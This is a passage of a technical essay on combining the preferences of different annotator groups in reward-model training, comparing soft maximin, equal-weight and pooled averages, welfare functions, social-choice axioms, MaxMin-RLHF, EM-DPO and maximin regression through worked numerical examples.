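Suppose a majority that supplies 90% of the comparisons prefers response A to response B with probability 0.9. A minority supplies the other 10% and prefers A with probability 0.4, so it leans towards B. If the reward model scores A above B by a margin m, the group losses are

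L_majority = log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.1m

L_minority = log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.6m

The minority's loss is higher by 0.5m, so soft maximin gives the minority exp(0.5m/τ) times the majority's weight. At the best margin, the model's prediction σ(m) equals the weighted average of 0.9 and 0.4. The weights depend on m, so this margin has to be found by numerical search.

| Rule | Margin | Predicted preference for A | Minority's weight | Majority loss | Minority loss |
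|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 1.735 | 85% | 10% | 0.336 | 1.203 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.619 | 65% | 50% | 0.493 | 0.802 |
| Soft maximin, τ = 1 | 0.488 | 62% | 56% | 0.527 | 0.771 |
| Soft maximin, τ = 0.1 | 0.180 | 54% | 71% | 0.625 | 0.715 |
| Soft maximin, τ = 0.01 | 0.026 | 51% | 79% | 0.683 | 0.696 |
| Hard maximin | 0 | 50% | 80% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Moving from the pooled average to hard maximin lowers the minority's loss by 0.51 nats, and most of that drop, 0.40 nats, comes from weighting each group equally. Soft maximin at τ = 0.1 lowers the loss by another 0.09 nats, and hard maximin lowers it by the remaining 0.02.

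The later reductions in the minority's loss also raise the majority's loss by more per nat. Moving from the pooled to the equal-weight average lowers the minority's loss by 0.40 nats and raises the majority's by 0.16. Moving from there to τ = 0.1 lowers the minority's by 0.09 and raises the majority's by 0.13, and going on to hard maximin lowers the minority's by 0.02 and raises the majority's by 0.07. At each point, the trade-off equals the ratio of the minority's weight to the majority's, so close to hard maximin the majority's loss rises by four nats for each nat the minority's falls.

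A developer who worries mainly that some groups supplied little data could therefore just use the equal-weight average. The argument for soft maximin rests on the smaller improvement it adds beyond that average. This would be a larger share of the total improvement if the groups supplied equal amounts of data, because the pooled average would then already be the equal-weight average.

In this example, soft maximin has an advantage over hard maximin because it preserves some of the information in the comparisons. Hard maximin sets the margin to zero, so fine-tuning gets no signal about this pair. Soft maximin at τ = 0.1 leaves a margin of 0.18, and fine-tuning with β = 0.1 then multiplies the odds of A over B by about 6. The equal-weight margin multiplies them by nearly 500, and the pooled margin by about 34 million. The group losses at τ = 0.1 and under equal weighting look fairly similar,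 but the resulting chatbots would behave very differently.

### Tilted empirical risk minimisation

The formula reached machine learning as a general training method through Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*. They define the tilted loss as

(1/t) · log[ (1/N) · Σ exp(t · loss_i) ]

where N is the number of examples. This is soft maximin with t = 1/τ and examples in place of groups. The name comes from exponential tilting in statistics, which reweights a probability distribution by an exponential factor. In a longer paper, *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021), they trace it through the simulation of rare events, bounds on extreme outcomes, and the theory of risk, where the same quantity is the entropic risk. They also show that the tilted loss equals the average loss plus a penalty that measures how far the exponential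 weights are from equal.

Li and colleagues prove that raising t never increases the largest loss at the solution and never decreases the average loss. In the one-pair example, lowering the temperature likewise reduces the minority's loss from 0.80 to 0.69 and raises the mean of the two losses from 0.65 to 0.69. The proof covers a class of simple models that includes logistic regression, so it applies to a reward model in which only the final layer is trained, but not to a full neural network. In Li and colleagues' tests, tilted training needed at most twice as many iterations as ordinary training, though a low temperature makes the objective curve more sharply.

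Unlike soft maximin as defined here, their group version multiplies each group's exponential by the group's share of the data, so at high temperatures it approaches the pooled average instead of the equal-weight average. In the one-pair example at τ = 1, their version gives a margin of 1.43 and leaves the minority with a loss of 1.07, compared with 0.77 when each group counts once. It needs τ = 0.1 to reach the margin of 0.488 that the version defined here reaches at τ = 1. Methods from two papers that report the same temperature may therefore protect a small group to very different degrees.

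*Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) counts each group once in the group version of the objective, assuming for simplicity that all groups are the same size. It shows that if there is a limit on how far each group's loss on new data can exceed its training loss, a similar limit holds for the tilted objective for all values of t at once. Developers can therefore try several values of t on the same data without losing the guarantee. They still need a useful limit for every group, which is hard to get for a group with few comparisons.

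The tilt can also be negative, which gives the most weight to the examples the model fits best. Li and colleagues used t = −2 to predict the activity of drug compounds when 40% of the training values were random. The error on clean test data was 1.10, compared with 2.83 for ordinary training and 1.07 for training with the random values removed. A positive tilt therefore makes sense if a group's loss is high because the model has neglected it, and a negative tilt if the loss is high because the group's labels are wrong.

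### Kolm-Pollak welfare

Economists use the same formula to judge unequal distributions. The Kolm-Pollak welfare function adds up −exp(−α · y) over people, where y is a person's income and α measures aversion to inequality. Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, use a form of it called the equally-distributed equivalent. This is the level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. For a burden z, where less is better, it is

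(1/k) · log[ (1/N) · Σ exp(k · z_i) ], with k > 0

which is soft maximin with k = 1/τ. The soft maximin value of 0.91 for group losses of 0.41 and 1.24 at τ = 1 therefore has a plain meaning: the rule considers this pair of losses exactly as bad as a loss of 0.91 for both groups.

Horton and colleagues apply the measure to the distances people travel to a supermarket. Suppose four residents travel an average distance of 100. If two live next to the supermarket and two live 200 away, the equivalent distance is 124 at an inequality aversion of 1 and 143 at an aversion of 2. If three live next to it and one lives 400 away, the figures are 143 and 191. The average is the same in both cases, while the maximum differs but depends only on the person who travels furthest.

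They prefer this measure to the better-known Atkinson index partly because it ranks situations the same way whether the data record a burden, such as pollution, or the matching benefit, such as clean air. They call this the mirror property. It matters for reward models because a loss is a burden.

The urban planning literature also offers a rough reference point for the temperature. Horton and colleagues multiply the aversion setting by Σz/Σz² to get k, and they describe settings between 0.5 and 2 as typical. For losses of 0.41 and 1.24, this range gives temperatures of about 0.5 to 2. A temperature of τ = 0.1 corresponds to an aversion of about 10, which by planners' standards is close to counting only the worst-off group.

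*Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (Fleurbaey and Zambrano, 2024) suggests another way to choose the temperature. Suppose two people have equal incomes and one of them could become limitlessly rich. Under the Kolm-Pollak function, the other may lose at most (log 2)/α to make this possible. For two groups under soft maximin, the limit is τ log 2, or 0.07 nats at τ = 0.1 and 0.69 at τ = 1. With G groups, the most that one group can lose for the sake of all the others is τ log G, which is also the limit on soft maximin's distance from the largest loss. A developer can therefore set the temperature by deciding how large a sacrifice is tolerable.

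Fleurbaey and Zambrano object that this limit doesn't depend on how poor people already are. Someone whose income is below (log 2)/α could lose all of it. They contrast this with the Kolm-Atkinson function, which protects a fixed fraction of income when inequality aversion is above 1: half at an aversion of 2 and about 70% at 3. A version of the objection applies to reward models. At τ = 0.1, soft maximin allows a sacrifice of up to 0.07 nats whether both groups start at a loss of 0.20 or 0.69. In the second case, the model could end up predicting one group's choices worse than guessing would.

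### Six axioms for combining rewards

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, argue for log-sum-exp from general principles. They first estimate a reward function for each person and then combine each response's N rewards into one:

(1/α) · log[ (1/N) · Σ exp(α · r_i) ]

When α is zero, the formula is defined as the plain average. As α falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest reward anyone gives the response. Because a reward is a benefit, only negative values of α protect the worst-off. For these values, τ = −1/α.

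The argument uses six axioms from social choice theory. Each one excludes some plausible alternatives.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising one person's reward and lowering nobody's is an improvement | The plain minimum, which ignores gains to anyone better off |
| Symmetry | Exchanging two people's rewards makes no difference | Extra weight for particular people |
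| Independence of unconcerned agents | A person with the same reward under both options doesn't affect the choice between them | The median, and penalties for distance from the average |
| Pigou-Dalton transfer principle | Moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, is an improvement | The plain average, and every positive α |
| Translation independence | Adding the same constant to everyone's reward leaves the ranking of options unchanged | Products and power averages of rewards |
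| Continuity | Small changes in rewards don't abruptly change the ranking | Comparing the worst-off first and using everyone else only to break ties |

According to Park and colleagues, only log-sum-exp and rules that rank options the same way it does satisfy all six axioms. As printed, their transfer principle holds the gap between two people fixed when it should hold their total fixed, which looks like a misprint. They also allow a positive α, even though that favours the best-off and so breaks the transfer principle. The axioms don't determine how negative α should be, so the temperature still has to be chosen.

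The argument carries over to group losses if we treat each group as a person and each loss as a negative reward. Hard maximin then violates monotonicity. If the worst-off group's loss is 0.80 under two reward models, hard maximin ranks them equally, even when every other group's loss is 0.30 under one and 0.70 under the other. Sen's tie-breaking method satisfies monotonicity but violates continuity, while soft maximin satisfies both axioms.

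A critic is most likely to reject the symmetry axiom, because applying it to groups ignores how many people each group contains. Someone who thinks people deserve equal treatment, and that groups matter only through their members, would apply symmetry to individuals instead. That would produce a version that weights groups by size.

Park and colleagues also discuss an alternative set of axioms that replaces translation independence with scale independence, under which multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes nothing. These axioms lead to power averages and products of rewards, which require a meaningful zero. Bradley-Terry scores have no meaningful zero, but their unit is meaningful because a margin of 1 always corresponds to a 73% preference, so translation independence suits them better.

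### Why it matters whether the rule smooths scores or losses

The printed version of translation independence is stronger than the one in the table because it lets us add a different constant to each person's reward. No rule can satisfy that version together with symmetry and the corrected transfer principle. For two people, the transfer principle makes rewards of (1, 1) better than (0, 2). If we add 1 to the first person's reward and subtract 1 from the second's in both options, the strong version preserves the ranking, so (2, 0) is better than (1, 1). But symmetry makes (2, 0) as good as (0, 2), so (0, 2) would also be better than (1, 1), which contradicts the transfer principle. Log-sum-exp satisfies translation independence only if everyone receives the same constant.

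This correction matters because reward scores have no common zero. Each group's Bradley-Terry scores carry their own arbitrary constant, so changing the convention for those constants adds a different number to each group's scores. In the following example, two groups score three responses. The first convention sets each group's lowest score to zero, and the second sets each group's highest score to zero. The last column gives the smoothed minimum at τ = 1.

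| Convention | Response | Group A | Group B | Smoothed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score is zero | X | 0 | 2 | 0.57 |
| | Y | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| | Z | 5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Highest score is zero | X | −5 | 0 | −4.31 |
| | Y | −4 | −1 | −3.36 |
| | Z | 0 | −2 | −1.43 |

Both conventions predict the same choices by both groups, but response Y wins under the first and response Z under the second, so the convention determines what the chatbot learns to say. Z has the highest plain average under either convention, because changing the convention shifts every response's average by the same amount.

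The same issue appears in a theorem that connects Park and colleagues' rule to another way of collecting feedback, in which people state a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. Under the theorem, pooling those probabilities with a matching formula gives the same result as applying log-sum-exp to the rewards. The proof requires everyone's constant to be equal and assumes a common bound on rewards to justify this, but a common bound isn't enough. If one person scores two answers at 0 and 1 and another scores them at 0 and 5, both have a lowest score of zero but their constants differ. The result holds if the developer first normalises the scores so that the exponentials of each person's scores add up to the same total, which is a reasonable convention but not one the preference data require.

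Applying soft maximin to losses needs no such convention, because the constants cancel in the margins before the exponential weighting. Losses are also on the same scale, since guessing gives every group a loss of 0.69. This is a strong reason to apply soft maximin to training losses, even though Park and colleagues' axioms concern rewards.

Losses can still differ between groups for reasons other than neglect. If a group's members often disagree with one another, its loss will be high under any reward model. At τ = 0.1, an extra 0.2 nats of loss multiplies the group's weight by 7.4, whether it comes from such disagreement or from poor fitting.

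## The case for fair averages or several reward models

Under both maximin rules, a group gains weight whenever the model fits it badly, whatever the cause. Some critics would rather fix the weights in advance, by how many people each group represents, and then average. Others train several reward models, because they think no single score can suit people who want opposite things, however the groups are weighted.

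### Harsanyi's argument for the average

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi described a thought experiment much like Rawls's but drew a different conclusion. In his version, the person choosing is equally likely to turn out to be anyone in the society. Harsanyi argued that rational people facing a gamble maximise their expected utility, and the expected utility of this gamble is the average utility across the society.

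In a 1975 reply to Rawls, Harsanyi imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, only the worst outcome of each choice counts, so the person should take the dull job. Rawls's condition for using maximin, that people can't estimate the odds, may hold before a chatbot's release. But developers can later tell roughly who the users are from usage records, which makes Harsanyi's argument harder to resist.

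Harsanyi also proved a theorem that does not rely on a thought experiment. It assumes that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Society must then rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Maximin violates the assumption that society ranks gambles by expected utility. When two groups have opposite favourites, maximin can prefer a coin toss between the two responses to either response for certain, whereas an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a gamble to both of its outcomes. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a fair society might well prefer the coin toss, because it gives both sides a chance. Anyone who agrees can reject that assumption and keep maximin.

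Harsanyi's average gives each person equal weight, so a group's weight should be its share of the chatbot's users. Neither the pooled average nor the equal-weight average uses these weights. If a group makes up 30% of users but supplied 10% of the comparisons, the developer should multiply its losses by 3 and everyone else's by about 0.78.

### How far balancing goes

Researchers usually balance data by giving every group equal weight. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. They either drew examples from small groups more often or discarded examples from large groups until all were the same size. Both methods roughly matched group DRO's worst-group accuracy except on MultiNLI, where group DRO was clearly ahead. Group labels mattered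 more for choosing between trained models than for training them. A developer who checks each group's accuracy on held-out comparisons when choosing a model may therefore get much of the benefit without changing the training objective.

In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network in the ordinary way, then retrained only its last layer on a small balanced dataset. This roughly matched the performance of group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA.

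For reward models, the closest evidence is Chakraborty and colleagues' simulation, in which changing the ratio between two groups from 10:1 to 1:1 raised the smaller group's accuracy from 42% to 70%. When the groups want opposite responses, a reward model is right for one and wrong for the other, so its average accuracy on those pairs is 50%. If both groups' test pairs were alike, an average accuracy of 68.6% therefore means that the groups agreed on at least 37% of pairs.

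Balancing can do little more if groups still disagree once they are equal in size. If one group prefers the first response 90% of the time and the other 10%, equal weights and hard maximin both predict 50%, which gives each group a loss of 0.69. With the earlier preferences of 90% and 40%, equal weights left the minority's loss at 0.80, and only shifting more weight toward the minority can lower it.

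The result of equal weighting also depends on how the developer divides annotators into groups. Suppose one group prefers the first response 90% of the time and another prefers it 10% of the time. If the developer splits the first group by age into two groups with the same preference, equal weighting raises the prediction from 50% to 63% and the 10% group's loss from 0.69 to 0.95. Hard maximin still gives 50%, because duplicating a group doesn't change which loss is largest. Weighting by numbers of users also avoids the problem, since the two halves share the original group's weight.

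### Average loss and average satisfaction

Harsanyi's argument is about average utility, which minimising the average log loss doesn't maximise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths. The last row of the table below follows from the scores in this example.

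| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's score | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B's score | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C's score | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Wins against a random rival | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average score, but a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons from these users ranks it first, because such a model ranks responses by how often they win. The data are already balanced, so reweighting the types equally changes nothing. The Bradley-Terry formula causes the problem by flattening strong preferences. A response preferred by a margin of 3 already wins 95% of the time, so raising the margin to 4 adds only three percentage points. *The Sign Estimator* likewise finds that standard training can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

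The ranking also depends on which responses the developer compares. Shirali and colleagues used a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car, and estimated each political group's scores for the four possible answers. Ranking by wins put a middling answer first, but a modest change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed the winner. The average score doesn't depend on how often each answer appears, and it was highest for "not at all likely".

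They also defend the average as the right way to combine scores from separate reward models. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores for each response can give the same ranking for every set of scores consistent with the preferences. This excludes the minimum and the product. The result generalises the earlier example in which changing the arbitrary constants changed the winner under a smoothed minimum. The theorem does not apply to maximin over training losses, because the constants cancel in the margins.

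The average is harder to learn than to defend, because populations with different average scores can produce the same win rates in anonymous comparisons. Suppose a third of annotators favour response A by a margin of 4 and the rest favour B by 1.05. A's average score is 0.63 higher than B's, but A wins half the comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent.

The loss in average reward can be large. Halpern and colleagues describe a worst-case bound for rewards between 0 and 1, in which η measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in reward. For large η, no rule that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee more than about 2/η of the best achievable average, and ordinary reward modelling can guarantee at most about 1/η. At η = 20, those limits are roughly 10% and 5%. Extra signals could help. For example, the time an annotator takes to decide carries information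 about how strong the preference is.

Shirali and colleagues show that a developer who knows which comparisons came from the same person can partly correct direct preference optimisation by pairing each comparison with another from that person. If every type of user labels every pair, the developer can recover the policy with the best average satisfaction exactly, given enough data, but only by using the pairs on which all types agree. With ten types whose choices are close to coin flips, that is about one pair in 500. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss function for training the policy directly can use the other pairs and still guarantee finding that policy. The developer can instead train a reward model for each type and average the scores, which requires more training and storage. People who want a fair average of satisfaction may therefore need several reward models as well.

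### What the MaxMin-RLHF theorem rules out

The best-known formal argument against a single reward model is the lower bound that Chakraborty and colleagues prove. It covers reward models that compute a score as a weighted sum of fixed features of a response. Write φ* for the weights of the pooled model and φ_g for those of a model fitted to group g alone. Then

‖φ* − φ_g‖ ≥ ε · (1 − w_g) / (4D)

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, which the paper calls the reward mismatch. On the right, w_g is the group's share of the comparisons, and D is an upper limit on the length of any response's feature vector. For another group j, ε is the distance between group g's choice probabilities and j's, minus the largest such distance from j for any other group. It has to be positive.

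In the earlier example, the majority and minority supply 80% and 20% of the data and have preferences of 90% and 10%. With two groups, ε is the full difference between their preferences, 0.8. If D is 1, the minority's mismatch is at least 0.8 × 0.8 / 4 = 0.16. If the responses have a single feature, equal to 1 for one response and −1 for the other, the actual mismatch is 1.62, about ten times the bound.

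With more groups, the bound applies only to the group furthest from j, so it doesn't cover a group whose preferences lie between the others'. In the proof, "minority" means the most distinctive group, which could supply most of the data.

A companion theorem extends the mismatch to the chatbot, giving a lower bound on how much group g loses, by its own reward function, when it gets the pooled policy instead of one trained for it alone. The bound rises as β falls, because a weaker penalty lets the policy optimize the wrong reward more strongly.

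The proof assumes that the pooled model's predictions exactly match the mixture of the groups' preferences. An exact match is possible with two responses, but generally not with three or more. More importantly, φ* is by definition the pooled fit, so the theorem doesn't cover a single reward model trained in another way. The same argument works with other fixed weights in place of the data shares, as long as the model can match the new mixture. Raising the minority's weight from 20% to 50% lowers the minority's bound from 0.16 to 0.10 and raises the majority's from 0.04 to 0.10.

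The theorem can't rule out all single reward functions, because MaxMin-RLHF itself outputs one policy, π. Any policy that can still produce everything the reference model can is the best policy for the single reward β · log(π/π_ref). Some single reward function would therefore have led to the same chatbot, and the separate reward models help the developer find it.

No training rule can make one set of scores match two groups with opposite preferences. To match a group that prefers the first response 90% of the time, its score must exceed the second's by 2.2. To match a group that prefers it 10% of the time, its score must be 2.2 lower. Separate reward models can record both margins, but a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer still has to favour one group or compromise.

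### Shared features and separate outputs

Separate reward models leave little data for small groups: PRISM's 1,500 participants average only 20 per country. With the shared layer that Mukherjee and colleagues propose as a remedy, each group's reward is

r_g(x, y) = f(x, y) · B · a_g

Here f is a fixed list of features from the language model. The matrix B, learned from everyone's comparisons, turns these features into K shared traits, such as brevity. Each group has its own mix of traits, a_g, made up of K non-negative weights that sum to one. Fine-tuning then uses the same objective as MaxMin-RLHF.

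According to their analysis, the error in a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the group's own number of comparisons under MaxMin-RLHF, but with the square root of the total number under their method. For a group with 1% of the data, this is a tenfold difference. The second bound can't hold for every group, though, because the mix a_g has to come from the group's own comparisons. If it did, a group that supplied no comparisons would still get an accurate model.

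The school mathematics test is the more demanding check of the claim that MaxMin-RLHF serves small minorities poorly, because the groups disagree about style. Both want correct answers, but the majority wants them short and the minority wants detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score and how often the minority's scoring rule rates the method's answer above one from a policy trained on the groups' true scores. That policy's average score is 0.415.

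| Minority share | Score, MaxMin-RLHF | Score, shared layer | Win rate, MaxMin-RLHF | Win rate, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The results support the claim for minorities of up to 10%, but a shortage of data doesn't explain the whole pattern. MaxMin-RLHF did worse at 5% than at 1%, and the shared layer's score mostly fell as the minority supplied more data. These differences are far larger than the reported errors of at most 0.004, which probably leave out the variation between training runs. In the film review test, the shared layer's lead in win rate was largest for a 20% minority (7.5 points) and smallest for a 5% minority (0.8 points), although sharing should help small groups most.

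### EM-DPO and the mixture of policies

Developers often have no group labels at all. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, infer types of annotator from the comparisons and train a language model for each type. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, starts with K copies of the language model and repeats two steps:

1. Compute the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, based on how well each copy predicts that person's choices.
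2. Train each copy by direct preference optimisation on everyone's comparisons, weighting each annotator by the probability of belonging to that copy's type.

MaxMin-RLHF assigns each annotator entirely to one group, while EM-DPO tracks the uncertainty about which group they belong to. The difference matters most when each annotator supplies little data. Suppose the first group's copy gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.7 and the second group's copy gives each 0.5. If both groups are equally likely at the start, one comparison raises the probability that the annotator belongs to the first group to 58%, and ten raise it to 97%.

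With only one comparison per person, even an unlimited number of annotators may not reveal the types. If half the population scores responses in exactly the opposite way to the other half, every response wins half its comparisons, just as it would if nobody had a preference. Chidambaram and colleagues show that asking each person to choose among three responses solves this problem, under a linear reward model and some further conditions. For example, if one half scores three responses at 1, 0 and −1 and the other half scores them at −1, 0 and 1, the population picks the middle response 24% of the time, while an indifferent population would pick it 33% of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can also be enough. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines a related ambiguity: disagreement may reflect lasting differences between people, or it may arise because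 many of them saw no clear winner but were forced to choose.

EM-DPO produces K language models, one for each user type, but the developer may not know a new user's type. The 2024 version therefore mixes the models in fixed proportions, chosen to minimise the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is the reward it loses by getting the mixture instead of the policy trained for it alone.

Chidambaram and colleagues use an example with two users and three responses to explain why they prefer regret. One user scores the responses at 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the other at 0, 10 and 1. Maximising the minimum reward selects the third response, which gives the first user 0.01 more than the second response would, and the second user 9 less. Minimising the largest regret selects the second response. Regret also doesn't depend on the arbitrary constants, because it compares rewards within one type.

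They tested the mixture on 200 simulated annotators of three types, each with a different favourite among three responses. The types made up 53.5%, 33.5% and 13% of the sample. Ordinary direct preference optimisation served only the largest type, whose members always got their favourite response. The mixture used each type's model about a third of the time, so all three types had the same regret and each user got their favourite about a third of the time. Ordinary training would score higher on Harsanyi's average, but the smallest type would clearly prefer the mixture. No compromise response was available because the types had nothing in common.

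The 2025 revision instead trains a single policy on comparisons weighted by type. As printed, its weights are proportional to exp(η · R_k), where R_k is type k's current regret and η is now a step size. This is soft maximin's weighting formula with regret in place of loss and a temperature of 1/η. So a method that began with several models uses nearly the same smoothing as soft maximin when the developer needs one chatbot for everyone.

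### Reward models that take the user into account

A personalised reward model uses information about the user as well as the prompt and response, so it can score the same response differently for different people. This information can be a group label, such as the country names in Ramesh and colleagues' survey prompts, or a summary of the user's earlier choices. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar and colleagues (2024) train an encoder to summarise a few of a person's comparisons as a short list of numbers, which the reward model uses as an input.

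If the groups truly want opposite things and the chatbot can answer each user separately, this is the most direct solution. In the earlier example with preferences of 90% and 10%, a model that is given the group can predict both correctly, and each group's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.33. No choice of group weights can achieve that with a single score.

However, the developer needs the same information when the chatbot is in use. Many users won't want to state their religion or politics, and guessing these from a conversation can be intrusive or wrong. If the system misidentifies a member of one of these groups and uses the other group's predictions, the expected loss for that person is 2.08, three times the loss under an even compromise. If such mistakes affect more than about 21% of users, the compromise has the lower average loss.

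Learning from a user's own choices removes the need for a group label but requires some history, so a new user gets roughly the average model at first. Training on narrow subsets of data can also make predictions worse, as it did for South Africa when Oh and colleagues fine-tuned a separate reward model for each country.

Some decisions also need one answer for everyone. A city council may publish a single AI-written summary of a disputed plan, and a developer may want the same rule on dangerous requests for all users. Shirali and colleagues note that a universal policy may be preferable where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Even with a perfect reward model for each group, the developer would still have to choose between an average, a minimum and a smoothed minimum, using scores that have no common zero.

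## Whether the groups share a preference to be found

Statisticians developed maximin methods for problems that don't require favouring one group over another. They had data from several sources, such as different years or brain recordings, and wanted one model of what the sources had in common. Soft maximin also began as a method for finding a shared signal. In reward modelling, the equivalent hope is that annotator groups agree on a good deal, perhaps that answers should be accurate and clear, and that training on the worst-fitted groups will identify what they agree on.

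### The maximin effect

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, work with linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of features. Each group g has its own true weights, or coefficients, b_g, and the aim is to find one set of coefficients, θ, for all the groups. They judge θ by its explained variance in each group, which is how much it lowers the average squared error compared with predicting the average outcome every time:

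V_g(θ) = 2 · θᵀCb_g − θᵀCθ

C is the covariance matrix of the features, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, C is the identity matrix and the formula becomes 2θ·b_g − |θ|², where |θ|² is the sum of the squared coefficients. The maximin effect is the θ that maximises the smallest explained variance across the groups.

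In their illustration, the first feature has a coefficient of 1 in every group, while the second has a coefficient that varies evenly between −4 and 6. Pooled regression gives the average coefficients, (1, 1). Its explained variance averages 2 but ranges from −8 to 12, and it is negative in 40% of groups, where predicting the average outcome would have worked better. The maximin effect, (1, 0), has an explained variance of 1 in every group.

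Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the maximin effect is always the point nearest to zero in the convex hull of the groups' coefficients. The convex hull is the set of all their weighted averages, so for two groups it is the line segment between them. The game between a model and an adversary shows why the result holds. If the adversary fixes a weight w_g for each group, the model's best reply is the weighted average b̄ = Σ w_g · b_g. Its weighted explained variance is b̄ᵀCb̄, which is the squared distance of b̄ from zero when distance is measured using C. The adversary minimises this by choosing the weights that bring b̄ closest to zero.

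At the solution, every group's explained variance is at least that squared distance, so no group does worse than it would with a constant prediction. If zero itself lies in the hull, the maximin effect is zero, and the model makes the same prediction whatever the features are. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat this as a warning that a standard regression may mislead, because its predictions could point the wrong way for some of the data. Adding a group can only enlarge the hull, so the maximin effect either stays where it is or moves closer to zero.

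Zero has this special role because they measure gains relative to a constant prediction. They also considered minimising the largest squared error, but one small group with unusual coefficients can then change the result greatly. Measuring gains from another point in the hull, such as the pooled coefficients, doesn't work either, because any move away from that point makes the predictions worse for at least one group, so the worst-case rule would always select that point.

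### Finding a signal that many recordings share

Magging, short for maximin aggregating, is a simple way to estimate the maximin effect. Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2014), in *Magging*, first fit a separate regression to each group. They then choose non-negative group weights that sum to one and minimise the average squared size of the combined predictions. They use those weights to average the groups' coefficients, which gives the final coefficients. Minimising the predictions can cancel effects that have opposite signs in different groups, but it keeps an effect that is the same in every group, because any weighted average leaves it unchanged.

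The method depends on the separate fits. In *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015) simulated 80 groups with 80 features. The groups shared a coefficient of 1 on one feature and had random coefficients on another. With 100 observations per group, almost none of the 1,000 confidence regions contained the true maximin effect, because the estimates were strongly biased towards zero. With about 120 or more observations per group, the regions had the intended 95% coverage.

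*Soft Maximin Estimation for Heterogeneous Data* (Lund, Mogensen and Hansen, 2018) instead fits one model to all the groups, using soft maximin with negative explained variance as the loss. When the groups are the same size, raising the temperature moves the estimate from the maximin effect, on the edge of the hull, to the pooled regression inside it.

Lund and colleagues compared soft maximin with pooling and magging in a simulation inspired by recordings of brain activity. Each of the 100 simulated groups had data containing the same brief pulse, hidden under random noise and waves specific to that group. They fitted each method to 14 groups at a time and tested it on 84 others, for 70 fits in all. The pooled estimate predicted no better than assuming there was no signal, and magging did only slightly better. Soft maximin recovered the pulse at τ = 0.01 and τ = 0.005 but not at τ = 0.5.

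These results support a rule that concentrates on the badly fitted groups, but they are weaker evidence for smoothing. The lowest temperature tested, which is the closest to hard maximin, gave the best predictions. Magging also approximates hard maximin, but it may have failed because it fits each noisy group separately, which soft maximin avoids. The comparison doesn't include a hard maximum fitted to all the groups at once.

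Smoothing had a clearer role in a test on real data. Lund and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle hire in Washington, DC, from the time of day, the day of the week and the weather, with the 12 months as groups. When they trained on 2011 and tested on 2012, pooling worked best. When they swapped the years, soft maximin worked best, at a temperature of about 33. This number isn't comparable with a temperature in nats, because explained variance here is in units of the hire data. Hard maximin wasn't the best choice in either direction.

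### How log loss leads to a coin toss

We can treat a reward model that scores responses by a weighted sum of features in much the same way. Its margin on a pair is θ · x, where x is the difference between the two responses' features. Guessing gives every group a log loss of 0.69 nats, so a group with loss L_g gains 0.69 − L_g over guessing, and minimising the largest loss is the same as maximising the smallest gain. Hard maximin on log losses therefore measures gains from a fixed baseline of indifference between the two responses, just as the maximin effect measures them from a constant prediction.

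For small margins the match is close. Suppose group g's true margin on a pair is m_g and the model's is m. Expanding the log loss around zero gives

0.69 − L_g ≈ (2 · m · m_g − m²) / 8

Averaged over pairs, the right-hand side is the explained variance divided by eight.

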